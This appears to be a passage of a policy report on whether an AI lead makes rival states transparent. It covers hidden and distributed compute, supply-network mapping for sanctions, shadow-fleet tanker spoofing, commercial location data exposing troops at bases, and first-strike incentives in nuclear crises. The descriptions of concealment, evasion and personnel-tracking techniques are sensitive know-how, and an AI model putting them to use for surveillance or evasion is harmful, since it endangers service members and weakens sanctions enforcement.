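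Two countries with equal computing power can get very different results from it. A report by RAND finds that, for language models from 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months as methods improved. If that rate still holds, a secret method eight months ahead of everyone else's has the same effect as doubling the number of chips. To make up for America's sevenfold lead in computing capacity with better methods alone, China would need to be almost two years ahead, which seems unlikely for the country as a whole. A single Chinese laboratory with a large share of the country's chips would need a much smaller advantage.

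Outsiders would have trouble seeing how a rival trains its AI or what it uses its chips for. A new training technique can fit in a few pages and a trained model on a few disks, so learning about them usually takes a spy, a hacker or a leak from an employee. Satellite images also can't show whether a data center is training a model or running a chatbot for millions of people. Epoch AI estimates that most AI computing power probably doesn't go to frontier AI, so a government could greatly expand a secret project by reassigning chips that outsiders already know about.

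Spreading the work over many sites hides it further. *Import AI 398* (Clark, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind method that greatly reduces the data distant sites must exchange while training one model. Suppose a state divides 100,000 H100-equivalents among 100 sites of about one megawatt, and each site has an independent 2% chance of discovery in a year. The chance that investigators find at least one is 87%, but each discovery reveals only 1% of the project's computing power. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* points out that the owner could also deny that a discovered site was part of anything larger.

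When a rival rents chips abroad, a satellite would find the data centre but could not tell whose work it was doing. About 36% of the computing power in ChinaTalk's estimate is outside China. Cloud companies know more about who uses their chips, and Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, think providers could probably detect customers who split up their work to avoid regulation. A leader whose companies own the chips could therefore learn more about rented computing than about a rival's own data centres, provided it required those companies to report. The major American cloud providers would not tell ChinaTalk how much of their computing serves Chinese firms.

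Unreleased models leave the fewest traces. Outsiders learned of Claude Mythos Preview because Anthropic announced it, but a government laboratory would have no reason to announce its own. Even a public model can be hard to judge. Pruet and colleagues note that models can do many tasks only with enough computing power to think at length, so a rival that tests one with too little may underestimate it.

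### What visibility does to the rivalry

A visible AI programme can calm a rival's fears. An American official worried that China was about to catch up in computing power could look at the Chinese data centre at Horinger, which Epoch AI expects to stay far behind xAI's Colossus 2 until at least 2028.

Visibility also makes agreements easier to check. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) estimates that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Koopmanschap and Barten add that inspectors would have to search for hidden chips only once if they could track every new chip from the factory. They think such tracking is feasible because few companies can supply the essential parts. One company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips. However, inspectors could not detect a better algorithm by counting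 chips.

Observers can also overestimate a rival's capabilities. At a Moscow air show in 1955, Western observers counted far more new bombers than the Soviet Union had, reportedly because the same aircraft flew past more than once. The resulting fear of a "bomber gap" helped the US Air Force argue for more bombers. A state today could similarly make its AI program look larger than it is with empty data halls and idle cooling towers.

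A lack of evidence can also feed suspicion. In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Joe Webster of the Atlantic Council suggests that a vast military complex near Beijing may conceal a project to build human-level AI. He acknowledges that there is no public evidence of large AI computing facilities there, but adds that China would hide them. As with Israel's listening devices in 1973, finding nothing is reassuring only if the search would probably have detected something that was there. Suppose officials think there is a 20% chance of a secret site. Finding nothing should lower that chance to about 5% if their agencies would detect such a site 80% of the time, but only to about 18% if they would detect it 10% of the time.

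A map of computing sites that reassures a rival can also serve as a target list. A government that worries about this may move its most important computing underground or scatter it among ordinary buildings. Its rival would then have less reason to believe any figures the government published, even accurate ones.

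## Mapping a rival's economy for sanctions and economic warfare

A state that knows which companies are buying chips, and for whom, can slow a rival's AI programme by refusing to sell it chips instead of bombing its data centres. This could be an easier way to satisfy premise 5 of the transparency argument, that acting on intelligence brings gains the rival cannot reverse. Cutting off a nuclear power's supplies is much less likely to start a nuclear war than attacking its missiles. But the state has to find out which supplies its rival cannot replace.

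### Watching a network and cutting it off

Companies tend to join whichever bank or messaging service already has the most users, so a few hubs end up with most of the connections in world trade and finance. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, describe two ways a state can exploit its authority over a hub. It can collect information about everyone who uses the hub (the panopticon effect, named after a prison design in which one guard could watch every inmate), or it can shut others out (the chokepoint effect). Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponised interdependence as a condition in which an actor can exploit such a position to gain a bargaining advantage.

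The United States has done both with SWIFT, the service that banks use to send each other payment instructions. After the September 11 attacks, it obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorists' money, and in 2012 American and European pressure led SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks. Farrell and Newman add that a state also needs suitable laws and institutions at home. The United States can make American internet companies hand over data, for example, but it has no domestic institutions for cutting other countries off the internet. The two effects can also conflict, since a bank that loses access to SWIFT will send its messages by another route, and those messages may be harder to read.

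Before the First World War, Britain was the centre of world trade, finance and insurance. Because the records passed through London, British military planners could see where strategic goods were going and how to interrupt them, even without computers. AI should matter more where the records are scattered and have to be pieced together.

### How to build the map

Customs records show what crossed a border, company registries show who owns the buyer, and payment records show who paid. Ship positions show where the cargo went. Contracts, websites and news reports provide some of the missing details. Software first has to recognise when one company appears under several names in these records. It can then draw a network of firms linked by supply relationships.

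Most of the world's supply network is missing from the data researchers can use. *Reconstructing supply networks* (Mungo, Brintrup and colleagues, 2023) counts fewer than 3 million firms in the main datasets, less than 1% of the roughly 300 million in the world. The best records come from value-added tax, because some governments log nearly every sale between firms in their country. A hacker who copied a rival's database of these records could therefore get a better map in one night than an analyst could build from years of reading public sources.

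Language models have made the public sources much more useful. In *Snippet-Driven Supply Chain Discovery with LLMs*, Fukada and Mizuno (2026) searched the web for the suppliers and customers of 130,685 Chinese firms and used a model to extract relationships from the short summaries in the search results. They found 722,115 links among 522,920 firms. For listed companies, that was 9.3 times as many links as in a standard database of their official disclosures. Huawei, which is not listed, had 1,610 links, while the best-connected firm in the database had 29.

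Only 38% of the links came from company, government or established financial-news websites, and Fukada and Mizuno did not measure how many links were correct. They also warn that firms may keep strategically sensitive relationships off the web, and those are the relationships that planners of economic warfare would most want to find.

In a sample of 100 firms, the model found about 20 times as many links when it read whole web pages instead of summaries, but it had to process 251 times as much text. At that rate, covering all 130,685 firms would take about 640 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models read), which would cost about $64,000 at an assumed price of 10 cents per million. Any government could afford that, and the experiment used a Chinese model that anyone can download. A large lead in AI therefore gives little advantage in mapping what is already public.

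Comparing two maps of the chip industry gives an idea of how much public sources miss. In *Reconstructing temporal multi-relational firm networks at scale using large language models*, Köse, Diem and colleagues (2026) extracted business links between firms from 170 million pages on chip companies' websites. In a test against human readers, 88% of the pages the model flagged did describe a business relationship, and the model found 70% of all the pages that described one. Among firms that also appear in S&P's commercial database, the web map has 1,692 supply links and S&P has 3,031, but only 380 are in both.

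S&P therefore has about 22% of the links found through the websites. If it also has 22% of all the links among these firms, there are about 13,500 in total, and the two maps together contain roughly a third of them. The true number could be higher, because both sources are more likely to include relationships that companies publicise, or lower, because some of the links are mistakes.

### Guessing the missing links

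Analysts can also predict links that no document mentions. A model learns from known networks that, for example, large firms have more suppliers, trade more with nearby firms and buy the inputs their products need. Mungo and colleagues report that such models score 0.91 to 0.95 on AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a real link above a random pair of unconnected firms (guessing would score 0.5). When a model trained on some countries predicted links in others from the same dataset, it still scored above 0.75. A model trained on a commercial database of mostly large firms did much worse on Ecuador's tax records.

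False alarms are the main problem, as in the search for missile launchers among ordinary trucks. Suppose 100,000 firms have ten suppliers each, for 1 million real links among about 10 billion possible ones. A model that found 80% of the real links and wrongly flagged 1% of the other pairs would list 800,000 real links and about 100 million false ones. Investigators can use predictions like these to decide where to look, but a government could not base sanctions on them.

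New companies are especially hard to map. *InterCorpRel-LLM* (2025) finds that general-purpose language models almost completely fail to identify supply links between two firms when neither was in the training data, although a specially trained model does far better. Sanctions evaders use newly registered shell companies, which have little history for any model to learn from.

An intelligence agency may have better evidence than economists do of which firms do business with each other. In one European country, two firms had about a 90% chance of doing business if their phone calls averaged more than 30 seconds a day, according to a study that Mungo and colleagues review. An agency that already collects phone records could apply this rule to a whole economy without listening to the calls.

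### Finding the supplier that matters

Once the map exists, analysts can rank firms by the damage their loss would do. The Economic Systemic Risk Index estimates how much of an economy's production would disappear if one firm failed, by simulating how shortages spread to its customers and lost orders to its suppliers. *Quantifying firm-level economic systemic risk from nation-wide supply networks* (2021) applied the index to Hungary's tax records. It found that about one firm in 3,000 was so critical that its failure alone could disrupt some 23% of national production, and that size alone did not explain which firms were this critical. *Catastrophic disruption cascades driven by the nonlinearity of systemic risk* (2026), which studies Ecuador, notes that many supply networks contain a small group of such firms.

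A firm's size can be a misleading guide to its importance. Suppose a factory assembles 100 missiles a month and buys parts from four suppliers. If it loses a supplier, it keeps working until its stock of that part runs out, then stops until it finds a replacement.

| Supplier | Share of spending on parts | Months of stock | Months to replace | Missiles lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel casings | 60% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
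| Engines | 25% | 2 | 4 | 200 |
| Circuit boards | 14% | 2 | 3 | 100 |
| Precision bearings | 1% | 1 | 12 | 1,100 |

Cutting off the factory's largest supplier would achieve nothing, while cutting off the smallest would stop the factory for 11 months. To choose the right target, a government would need to know the factory's stocks and replacement times. An engineer inside the factory would know both, but customs and payment records seldom show them.

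The rival can also protect the factory cheaply by stockpiling bearings. Eleven more months' supply would cost 11% of what the factory spends on parts in one month, and the same embargo would then not reduce its missile output. A secret weak point is therefore valuable mainly until the leader first uses it or the rival finds it with its own map.

### Finding tankers that hide

Oil exports are a good test of economic transparency because tankers are enormous and their owners try hard to disguise them. Comparing radar images with position broadcasts reveals ships that aren't broadcasting, but such ships aren't necessarily smuggling. Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues (2024), in *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*, found that 72 to 76% of the world's industrial fishing vessels do not appear in public tracking. The method in *SAR Vessel Detection and Gross Tonnage Estimation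 from Heterogeneous Datasets* (2026) therefore also estimates each ship's type and tonnage from the radar image, to judge whether it should be broadcasting.

Fernández-Villaverde, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Charting the Uncharted*, searched tankers' position signals for suspicious behaviour. Nobody had a reliable list of smugglers to train software on, so they used software that grouped tankers by behaviour. Warning signs included a long gap in signals near a sanctioned port, or two nearby ships turning off their signals at the same time, perhaps to transfer oil. From 2017 to 2023 they found an average of 555 "dark" tankers, about a quarter of the world's crude oil fleet. These carried 9.3 million tonnes a month, or roughly 2.2 million barrels a day.

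Radar also corrects trade figures that rely on ships' position signals. In *Watching Trade from Space*, Jung (2026) measured how much each port changed between radar images as ships came and went and cranes moved containers. After the sanctions of February 2022, activity measured by radar at Russia's Baltic and Black Sea ports roughly doubled relative to activity measured by position signals. At Russia's eastern ports, the two measures continued to move together. Relying on the signals alone would therefore have overstated how far Russian trade had shifted east. However, Jung's method is much better at ranking ports by activity than at estimating their tonnage.

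Other ships broadcast false positions or identities. On July 6, 2025, the 333-metre tanker *Skipper* was broadcasting a position in the Persian Gulf where a radar satellite detected nothing, according to SkyTruth's *Analysis Shows Intercepted Oil Tanker Demonstrated Spoofing Activity* (2026). Two days later it was at an Iranian oil terminal. Hastings, Hasani and Goh (2026), in *We tracked a ship in North Korea's shadow fleet*, describe a tanker that took over another ship's identification number and had its deck repainted from red to green. In a manoeuvre known as a "handshake", a tanker meets a fishing vessel and the two sail away broadcasting each other's identities, according to FleetLeaks' *Putin's Shadow Fleet Maneuvers Emerge in British Isles Water* (2026).

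Governments have become better at finding these ships than at stopping them. *45 Shadow Fleet Tankers Trace to One Hong Kong Nominee* (Romi, 2026) used ownership records to connect 45 tankers in the Russian trade, but 42 of them were already under sanctions. Britain and the European Union have sanctioned nearly 700 tankers in two and a half years, and more than 80 ships switched to the Russian flag between July and September 2026, according to FleetLeaks' *Russian 'Dark Fleet' Exploits AIS to Evade Sanctions* (2026). A Russian flag makes a ship easier to identify, but a navy that boards it risks a confrontation with Russia.

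The American coast guard seized *Skipper* off Venezuela in December 2025. The ship had long been under sanctions and was one of about 30 sanctioned tankers in the area, according to PBS's *Seizure of rogue oil tanker off Venezuela signals new U.S. crackdown*. Tracking helped expose its false position, but the larger change was Washington's decision to board such ships. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues suggest that Washington had held back partly because smuggled oil lowered Chinese manufacturers' costs, and so the prices of goods that America and Europe imported from China.

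### Parts for Russian weapons

Western governments learned what Russia's arms industry needed partly by taking its weapons apart. In August 2022 the Royal United Services Institute in London reported that 27 Russian military systems contained at least 450 kinds of foreign-made component, most of them from American companies. The United States and its allies later agreed on a list of 50 customs codes for the goods that mattered most, so customs officers and banks knew what to look for.

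Russia rerouted its purchases through China, Hong Kong, Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and Central Asia. The Kyiv School of Economics calculated that Russia imported about $8.8 billion of these battlefield goods in the first ten months of 2023, only 10% less than before the controls. The detours were often easy to see without AI. For example, the European Union's exports to Kyrgyzstan, a country of about seven million people, rose roughly tenfold between 2021 and 2023.

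Pressure on banks worked better for a while. In December 2023 President Biden threatened to cut foreign banks off from the American financial system if they handled payments for Russia's military suppliers. Chinese and Turkish banks began to delay or refuse payments. China's exports of the listed goods to Russia fell from over $600 million in December to about $300 million a month the following spring, according to Nathaniel Sher of the Carnegie Endowment. Traders then moved to smaller banks and more intermediaries.

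Export controls made Russia pay more, but it kept producing missiles and drones. Economists at the Bank of Finland found that the prices Russia paid for export-controlled goods from China rose by 87% from 2021 to 2024, compared with 9% for similar goods that China sold elsewhere.

Better maps might have helped governments close some routes sooner, but governments were slow to act even on the routes they knew about. The American agency that enforces export controls had only about a dozen officers abroad to check where goods had gone. The US government also avoided sanctioning China's largest banks in 2024 and 2025, because doing so could have badly damaged the American economy too. Better analysis would not solve this problem for premise 4, which assumes that the leader's government acts in time.

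### Chips against rare earths

The United States used a chokepoint against China in October 2022, when it restricted sales of advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. The rules also covered many foreign products made with American technology. They have helped America keep its large lead in computing power, even though China still gets access to some restricted chips by smuggling or renting them.

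China has a chokepoint of its own, because it refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals. In April 2025 it began requiring licences to export seven of them, including two that are critical for the powerful magnets in electric cars and missiles. A magnet shortage forced Ford to close a Chicago car factory for a week in May. In July, after China promised in a deal to speed up the licences, Washington lifted restrictions on chip-design software that it had imposed weeks earlier.

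That October China announced controls on five more rare earths and on foreign products that contain Chinese ones, a technique the United States had already used for chips. It suspended these controls after talks with Washington. On November 9, 2026, a day before the suspension was to end, China extended it to January 10, 2027, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). The licences from April 2025 are still in force. A separate suspension of curbs on critical mineral exports to the United States lasts until January 27, 2027, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026).

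The United States could see this weakness without better intelligence. China had cut rare-earth exports to Japan during a dispute in 2010, and Japan spent the following years finding other suppliers, which reduced its dependence on China from about 90% to about 60%. The United States had the same warning but did much less, because Chinese rare earths were cheap and new refineries are slow and expensive to build.

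China's export licences also let it map its rivals' economies. In June 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials were asking foreign companies for production details, and sometimes customer lists, before approving exports. A government that collects thousands of such forms can learn which factories depend on which magnets and roughly how long their stocks would last. China could get this information without a lead in AI, because the companies had to supply it to keep their factories running.

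## Whether open or closed societies are easier to read

China learned about foreign factories by making companies fill in export licence forms, but it can learn much about the United States by reading what Americans publish. Premise 3 of the transparency argument requires the leader to see its rivals far better than they see it. If the leader is easier to read than its rivals, a rival with worse AI might see as much as the leader does.

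### What Americans publish

Congress holds public hearings on weapons programmes and publishes most of their budgets. Agencies advertise contracts so that companies can compete for them. Court filings show how investigators caught smugglers, and engineers name their employers and projects on networking sites.

*Information Environment* (2025), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), shows how such items can be combined. The auditors invented their scenarios but based them on material they had found online. For an aircraft carrier, they found ship coordinates on tracking websites, relatives' posts about visiting sailors in port, and a private social media group where the ship's own press team had described the make-up of its squadrons. An enemy could combine the coordinates with press releases about port visits to project the ship's route. In another case, a press release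 about a service member who had finished sniper training led the auditors to photos of that person's family.

The audit is public too, so any foreign intelligence officer can read that eight of the ten military organisations examined had not assessed the threat in all the required areas. Publishing it also pressures the Pentagon, which fully accepted 11 of the 12 recommendations.

### From phone records to a map of a base

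Many phone apps and advertising systems record a phone's location, and companies called data brokers sell these records. A typical record contains a device number, a location and a time, but no name.

The best-documented case involves American bases in Germany. CSIS's *The European Front in Commercial Data Exploitation* describes how journalists got hundreds of thousands of location signals from thousands of phones at three sites, including Büchel, where the United States reportedly keeps up to 15 nuclear weapons. According to Heise's *Media research*, an American data trader had given away 3.6 billion location records, so the journalists didn't need to hack anything.

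To use such data, an analyst draws a boundary around the base and selects the phones that are inside it on working days. Each phone's overnight location is probably its owner's home, and an address often leads to a name. The journalists could follow phones to the schools that the Americans' children attended, and four phones from Ramstein air base to a brothel. By combining such records, none of them secret by itself, a foreign service could learn who works at a sensitive base, where they live and which of them it might blackmail.

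The trade is so opaque that the source of the data is disputed. According to 404 Media's *The Murky Ad-Tech World Powering Surveillance of US Military Personnel*, a Florida broker told a US senator that it had bought the data from a Lithuanian company, which denies involvement. Europe's strict privacy law did not prevent the sale.

Enemies have apparently used such data in war. In April 2026 the US military command for the Middle East told Congress it had received several reports of adversaries using commercial location data to target or watch its people, according to *Foreign Adversaries Are Using Commercial Location Data to Target U.S. Servicemembers*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office. The command did not name the adversaries. Personal details are also cheap. GAO cites researchers who bought records on service members for as little as 12.5 cents each. At that price, records on all of the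 roughly 1.3 million active-duty troops would cost about $160,000.

### Chinese companies watching American forces

Before the United States attacked Iran in February 2026, the Chinese company MizarVision used AI to count American aircraft at bases in Israel, Saudi Arabia and Qatar and to follow two aircraft carriers. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces* (2026), a reprint from the Washington Post, reports that MizarVision combined Chinese and Western data. Army Recognition's *Iran Uses Chinese AI Satellite Imagery to Target U.S. Military Bases* reports that American defence intelligence believes Iran used the company's labelled images for targeting.

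American officials disagree about how dangerous these companies are. MizarVision says it tracked the build-up to the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, "months in advance". But the visible build-up did not reveal the decision to use the forces, and the raid took Beijing by surprise.

Sherman (2026) points out in *Iran War Shows Adversaries Can Exploit Big Data, Too* that open data is most useful to states with the money, computing power and trained analysts to interpret it. China has all of these, so it gains the most from American openness, and it is also the rival that matters most for premise 3.

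### What China has closed, and what outsiders still found

China's government censors the press and chooses which statistics to release. In August 2023 it stopped publishing the youth unemployment rate, which had reached a record 21.3%. It resumed the following January with a new method that left out students and gave a much lower figure.

Since 2021 China has also cut foreigners off from data that people in China still use. That autumn, as new data laws took effect, the number of ship signals that foreign tracking companies received from Chinese waters fell by about 90% in three weeks. Satellites can pick up the same signals, but less reliably in crowded ports. In 2023 CNKI, the main database of Chinese academic work, stopped giving many foreign universities access to theses, conference papers and statistical yearbooks. The financial data company Wind restricted foreigners' access to company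 registration records.

The Wall Street Journal reported that studies by American think tanks had helped prompt these restrictions. In one such study, from 2021, Ryan Fedasiuk and two colleagues at Georgetown University examined 343 Chinese military contracts for AI equipment, taken from more than 66,000 public procurement records. They estimated that China's armed forces were spending over $1.6 billion a year on AI. They could also tell what many of the purchases were for.

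The restrictions have not stopped this kind of research. In 2024 researchers at the Middlebury Institute in California studied satellite images of a mountain site in Sichuan province and at first suspected that China was building a reactor there to make plutonium for weapons. Procurement notices, personnel files and environmental studies pointed instead to a prototype reactor for a large warship, probably an aircraft carrier. China could stop publishing such notices, but open bidding helps it stop officials from overpaying their friends.

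Some things can be learned without documents, because censorship does little to hide a construction site from a satellite. In 2021, Middlebury researchers used commercial satellite images to find about 120 missile silos under construction in the desert near the city of Yumen.

### One theft can expose a billion people

Closed states also collect enormous amounts of information about their own people, which helps them catch spies. In 2010 the United Arab Emirates took less than a month to identify the Israeli agents who had killed a Hamas leader in Dubai, using security cameras, travel records and phone records, according to CSIS.

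But a central database also gives a thief one place to look. In 2022 an anonymous seller offered what he said were Shanghai police records on a billion people for ten bitcoins, then about $200,000, or 0.02 cents a person. The lowest price researchers paid for American service members' data was about 625 times as high. Reporters phoned people listed in a sample and confirmed some of the details. Security researchers found that for more than a year, anyone could have reached the database through a web page that required no password.

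In February 2024 somebody posted more than 500 internal files from I-Soon, a company that hacks foreign targets for Chinese police and intelligence agencies. The files revealed the company's customers, targets and tools, along with employees' complaints about pay. Russia is also prone to leaks, as the phone records in the Navalny case showed.

The United States has suffered thefts on a similar scale. In 2015 it discovered that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had copied background-check files on 21.5 million people from the Office of Personnel Management. Applicants for security clearances have to list their debts, foreign contacts and past drug use, so the files could help a foreign intelligence service decide whom to try to recruit.

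The files could also help expose spies, because they covered State Department employees but not most CIA officers. A supposed diplomat in Beijing who did not appear in them might work for the CIA. The Washington Post reported that the CIA withdrew some officers from the embassy there as a precaution.

Central surveillance therefore makes a closed state easier to read only if somebody gets the data out. An AI lead should then help a great deal. The Shanghai seller advertised 23 terabytes, far more than any team of analysts could read. An AI lead should help less with a public document such as a press release about a carrier, which a person can read without AI.

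### When the secret files are wrong

Officials in a closed society may hide bad news from their own rulers. In 1958, under pressure to show that Mao's Great Leap Forward was working, Chinese officials reported a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes. The government later put it at about 200 million. By then it had used inflated reports to decide how much grain to take from villages, which contributed to a famine that killed tens of millions of people. A spy who copied the government's secret files would have reported nearly twice the real harvest.

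In 2007 Li Keqiang, then the party chief of Liaoning province, told the American ambassador that Chinese economic growth figures were "man-made" and that he preferred to look at electricity use, rail freight and bank loans. His remarks became public because Chelsea Manning leaked the ambassador's cable, so a failure of American secrecy revealed a Chinese official's private doubts.

Outsiders can sometimes check an autocracy's growth figures better than its ruler can. The economist Luis Martínez compared countries' official growth figures with satellite measurements of their light at night, and estimated that autocracies exaggerate their annual growth by about 35%.

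However, false reports can still help an outsider predict what a ruler will do. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, its security service reportedly told Vladimir Putin to expect little resistance. The reports were wrong, but an outsider who stole them and assumed that Putin believed them would have had good reason to expect an invasion. French intelligence misjudged Putin because it relied on its own, more accurate estimate of how damaging the war would be for Russia.

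Democratic governments hide bad news too, but journalists can expose it. In May 2026 the Washington Post counted 228 damaged or destroyed structures and pieces of equipment at 15 American military sites in the Middle East, far more than Washington had acknowledged. Iran had published many of the pictures the newspaper used. *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026) reports that the newspaper checked 109 of these pictures against images from a European public satellite programme.

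### What democracies could hide, and the price

The Post needed Iranian pictures because American companies were withholding theirs. Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026) reports that Planet Labs, which photographs most of the world's land daily, delayed its images of the region by four days in early March and then by 14. In April it began withholding them indefinitely at the US government's request. SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported in July that Planet had restored access. But in November, Abdel-Ghani's *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (2026) and Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) still described restrictions that also covered Gaza and southern Lebanon.

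Sam Lair, a weapons researcher, told Columbia Journalism Review that delaying the release of satellite images by two weeks would solve the problem of their use in targeting. By then an aircraft has probably moved, but damage to a building is still visible. Even a short delay can withhold evidence in the first few days after a strike, when governments and their critics argue about it most. Satellite images helped reporters show that the United States had probably hit an Iranian elementary school, killing 175 people, while the Pentagon was disputing it.

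An indefinite ban harms the public much more and seems to add little protection. Iran has its own sources of images, and there is no evidence that it used any from American companies. According to Kelevitch, European export controls had also delayed some images of the Gulf of Oman by mid-July, after an American request. Washington can't expect the same help from China. To Vima, a Greek newspaper, quotes one supplier that advertises data from more than 130 satellites "with no export license delays".

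Restricting the sale of location data looks like a better trade-off, since voters don't need to know where soldiers sleep to judge their government. A Justice Department rule from January 2025 bars some bulk sales to hostile countries, but Pentagon officials told GAO that brokers can still sell to buyers in other foreign countries, who might pass the data on to hostile ones. The armed services have also turned off the advertising IDs on military phones. Apps can still track people in more complicated ways, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US military turns off location trackers on devices*.

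Closing hearings and hiding budgets would protect more, but would also weaken public scrutiny the most. Committees of elected politicians can oversee secret programmes, as they already do for the intelligence agencies. But outside experts would no longer find mistakes that the committees had missed, and voters would have to trust both the agencies and their overseers.

### When each side has the advantage

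Suppose an open leader exposes 100 useful facts and its closed rival exposes 50. Each side finds some share of what the other exposes, depending on how good its own AI is.

| Situation | Share the leader finds | Share the rival finds | Facts the leader learns | Facts the rival learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both have weak AI | 40% | 15% | 20 | 15 |
| Both have good AI | 80% | 50% | 40 | 50 |
| Both find nearly everything | 95% | 90% | about 48 | 90 |

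The leader stays ahead only while it finds more than twice the share that its rival finds. Once the rival can find half of what the leader exposes, even perfect AI cannot put the leader ahead. The numbers are invented, but as both sides approach the limit of what the evidence contains, an AI lead matters less and the difference in openness matters more.

The closed rival is likely to learn more when the subject is people, budgets or routine deployments, and when ordinary AI is good enough to combine the evidence. The open leader does better when the evidence is too large to hide from satellites, or when it can steal a central database that its rival could not process as well. It also gains if it can check information that the rival's own officials have falsified.

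Openness matters much less for nuclear forces. American newspapers report where aircraft carriers are, but the navy keeps the patrol areas of its missile submarines secret. An open society can continue to keep such secrets without closing its hearings or its press.

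## How one-sided transparency changes the incentive to strike first

A government with well-hidden missiles can wait in a crisis, because it could retaliate even after a surprise attack. If a rival with an AI lead learned to find those missiles, both governments might have reasons to act sooner. The AI leader might want to strike while it could, and the other government might want to fire its missiles before it lost them. This risk is relevant to premise 5 of the transparency argument, because finding a rival's missiles gains the leader little if the rival responds by launching them.

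### Why seeing more could prevent a war or cause one

Fearon (1995) argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that if two governments knew how a war between them would end, they could agree on roughly that outcome in advance and avoid the destruction. They sometimes fail to agree partly because each knows more than the other about its own strength and resolve, and each has a reason to misrepresent both. Better information about a rival should therefore make war less likely.

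When only one side gets the information, however, it has a reason to keep what it learns secret. A leader that has located its rival's missiles can't easily say so in a negotiation, because the rival would move them. Fearon describes a similar problem before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, when Japan would have had to give away its plans to explain why it expected to do well. A rival that doesn't know its missiles are visible may keep refusing terms that it would accept if it knew.

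Vulnerability can also cause a war that neither side wants. In *Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, first published in 1958, Schelling (1980) imagines an armed householder who meets an armed burglar downstairs. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

In Fearon's model, two states divide a prize they both want, and an agreement lasts only if neither would do better by attacking first. State A's share must be at least its chance of winning if it strikes first, minus its cost of war, and at most its chance of winning if B strikes first, plus B's cost of war. If the prize is worth 100 and war would cost each side 15, an agreement can last only if A's chance of winning is at most 30 percentage points higher when it strikes first than when B does.

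| A's chance of winning if A strikes first | A's chance if B strikes first | Shares for A that would keep the peace |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 35 to 65 |
| 60% | 40% | 45 to 55 |
| 70% | 30% | None |

In the last row, both states would still prefer some peaceful division to a war, but neither could trust the other to keep to it. Fearon doubts that this extreme case is common. European leaders in 1914 greatly overrated the advantage of attacking first, but he thinks even that belief mainly left less room for compromise in a crisis that had other causes.

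### When striking first looks better than waiting

Suppose a leader must decide in a crisis whether to attack its rival's nuclear forces or wait. Let L be the leader's loss from a full attack by the rival, r the share of the rival's weapons that would survive a first strike, w the leader's estimate of the chance of war if it waits, and c its other losses from striking. The leader's expected loss is rL + c if it strikes and wL if it waits. Striking therefore looks better when rL + c < wL, or equivalently when w > r + c/L.

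| Share of enemy weapons that survives | Chance of war above which striking looks better, if c = 0 | The same, if c is a fifth of L |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 25% |
| 20% | 20% | 40% |
| 50% | 50% | 70% |
| 90% | 90% | Never |

A government would set c at zero only if it cared nothing about killing millions of people in the rival country, about fallout, or about its allies' reaction. But the table shows why finding hidden missiles could be so dangerous. Cutting the share of missiles that survive from 50% to 5% lowers the threshold by 45 percentage points, whatever the value of c.

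In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, Ellsberg (1960) called a threshold of this kind the "critical risk" and applied it to a proposal to put unprotected American missiles in Europe. The missiles would have done little to strengthen American retaliation, because a surprise attack could destroy them, but they would have made an American first strike more damaging. Moscow would then have needed less evidence of a coming American attack before it preferred to strike. Sensors that track a rival's launchers could have the same effect, since they are much more useful to an attacker than to a state that only wants to retaliate.

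The model assumes damage is proportional to the number of warheads that arrive. But the first few might do most of the harm, because the rival would aim them at the largest cities. If damage grew with the square root of that number, the surviving 5% would do 22% of the full damage, and the threshold with c at zero would rise from 5% to 22%. Sam Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that nuclear experts have long disagreed on this point. Most academics think destroying 90% of an enemy's weapons would achieve little, since the rest would still be devastating, but American policy has long treated losing two cities as very different from losing 20.

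The formula also leaves out the option of backing down, which can end a crisis without a strike. *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age* (Powell, 1989) identified conditions under which a crisis stays completely stable even though striking first has advantages.

### How false alarms make fear grow

Schelling found that fear need not grow when both sides calculate calmly. If each knows the chance that the other simply wants to attack, and that chance is too low to make either strike in self-defence, neither has any further reason to fear an attack. Fear can grow when people act out of nervousness, or when a warning system can mistake a seagull for a bomber. A worried government will act on weaker evidence, which makes a mistaken attack more likely. Its rival then has more to fear and may lower its own standard of evidence.

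Suppose each side's chance of attacking is 2% for its own reasons, plus half the chance it sees of the other attacking. Both settle at 4%, because 2% plus half of 4% is 4%. If each added nine-tenths instead of half, they would settle at 20%. With c at zero, a leader that expected 5% of enemy weapons to survive would wait at 4% and strike at 20%.

### What the weaker side can do

The weaker side can respond without matching the leader's AI. One option is launch on warning, which means firing when satellites and radars detect an attack, before the incoming warheads land. Suppose only 5% of the weaker side's weapons would survive a strike, but it has an even chance of launching its whole arsenal in time. The leader would then face 52.5% of that arsenal on average, and the leader's threshold with c at zero would rise from 5% to 52.5%.

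That is a strong deterrent, but it makes peace depend on the warning system. If there were one chance in 1,000 each day that a false alarm would cause a launch, the chance over a 30-day crisis would be about 3%. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) recounts the best-known close call. In 1983 a Soviet warning system signaled an incoming American attack, but the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction. He was right, but an officer who trusted the system more might have reported an attack.

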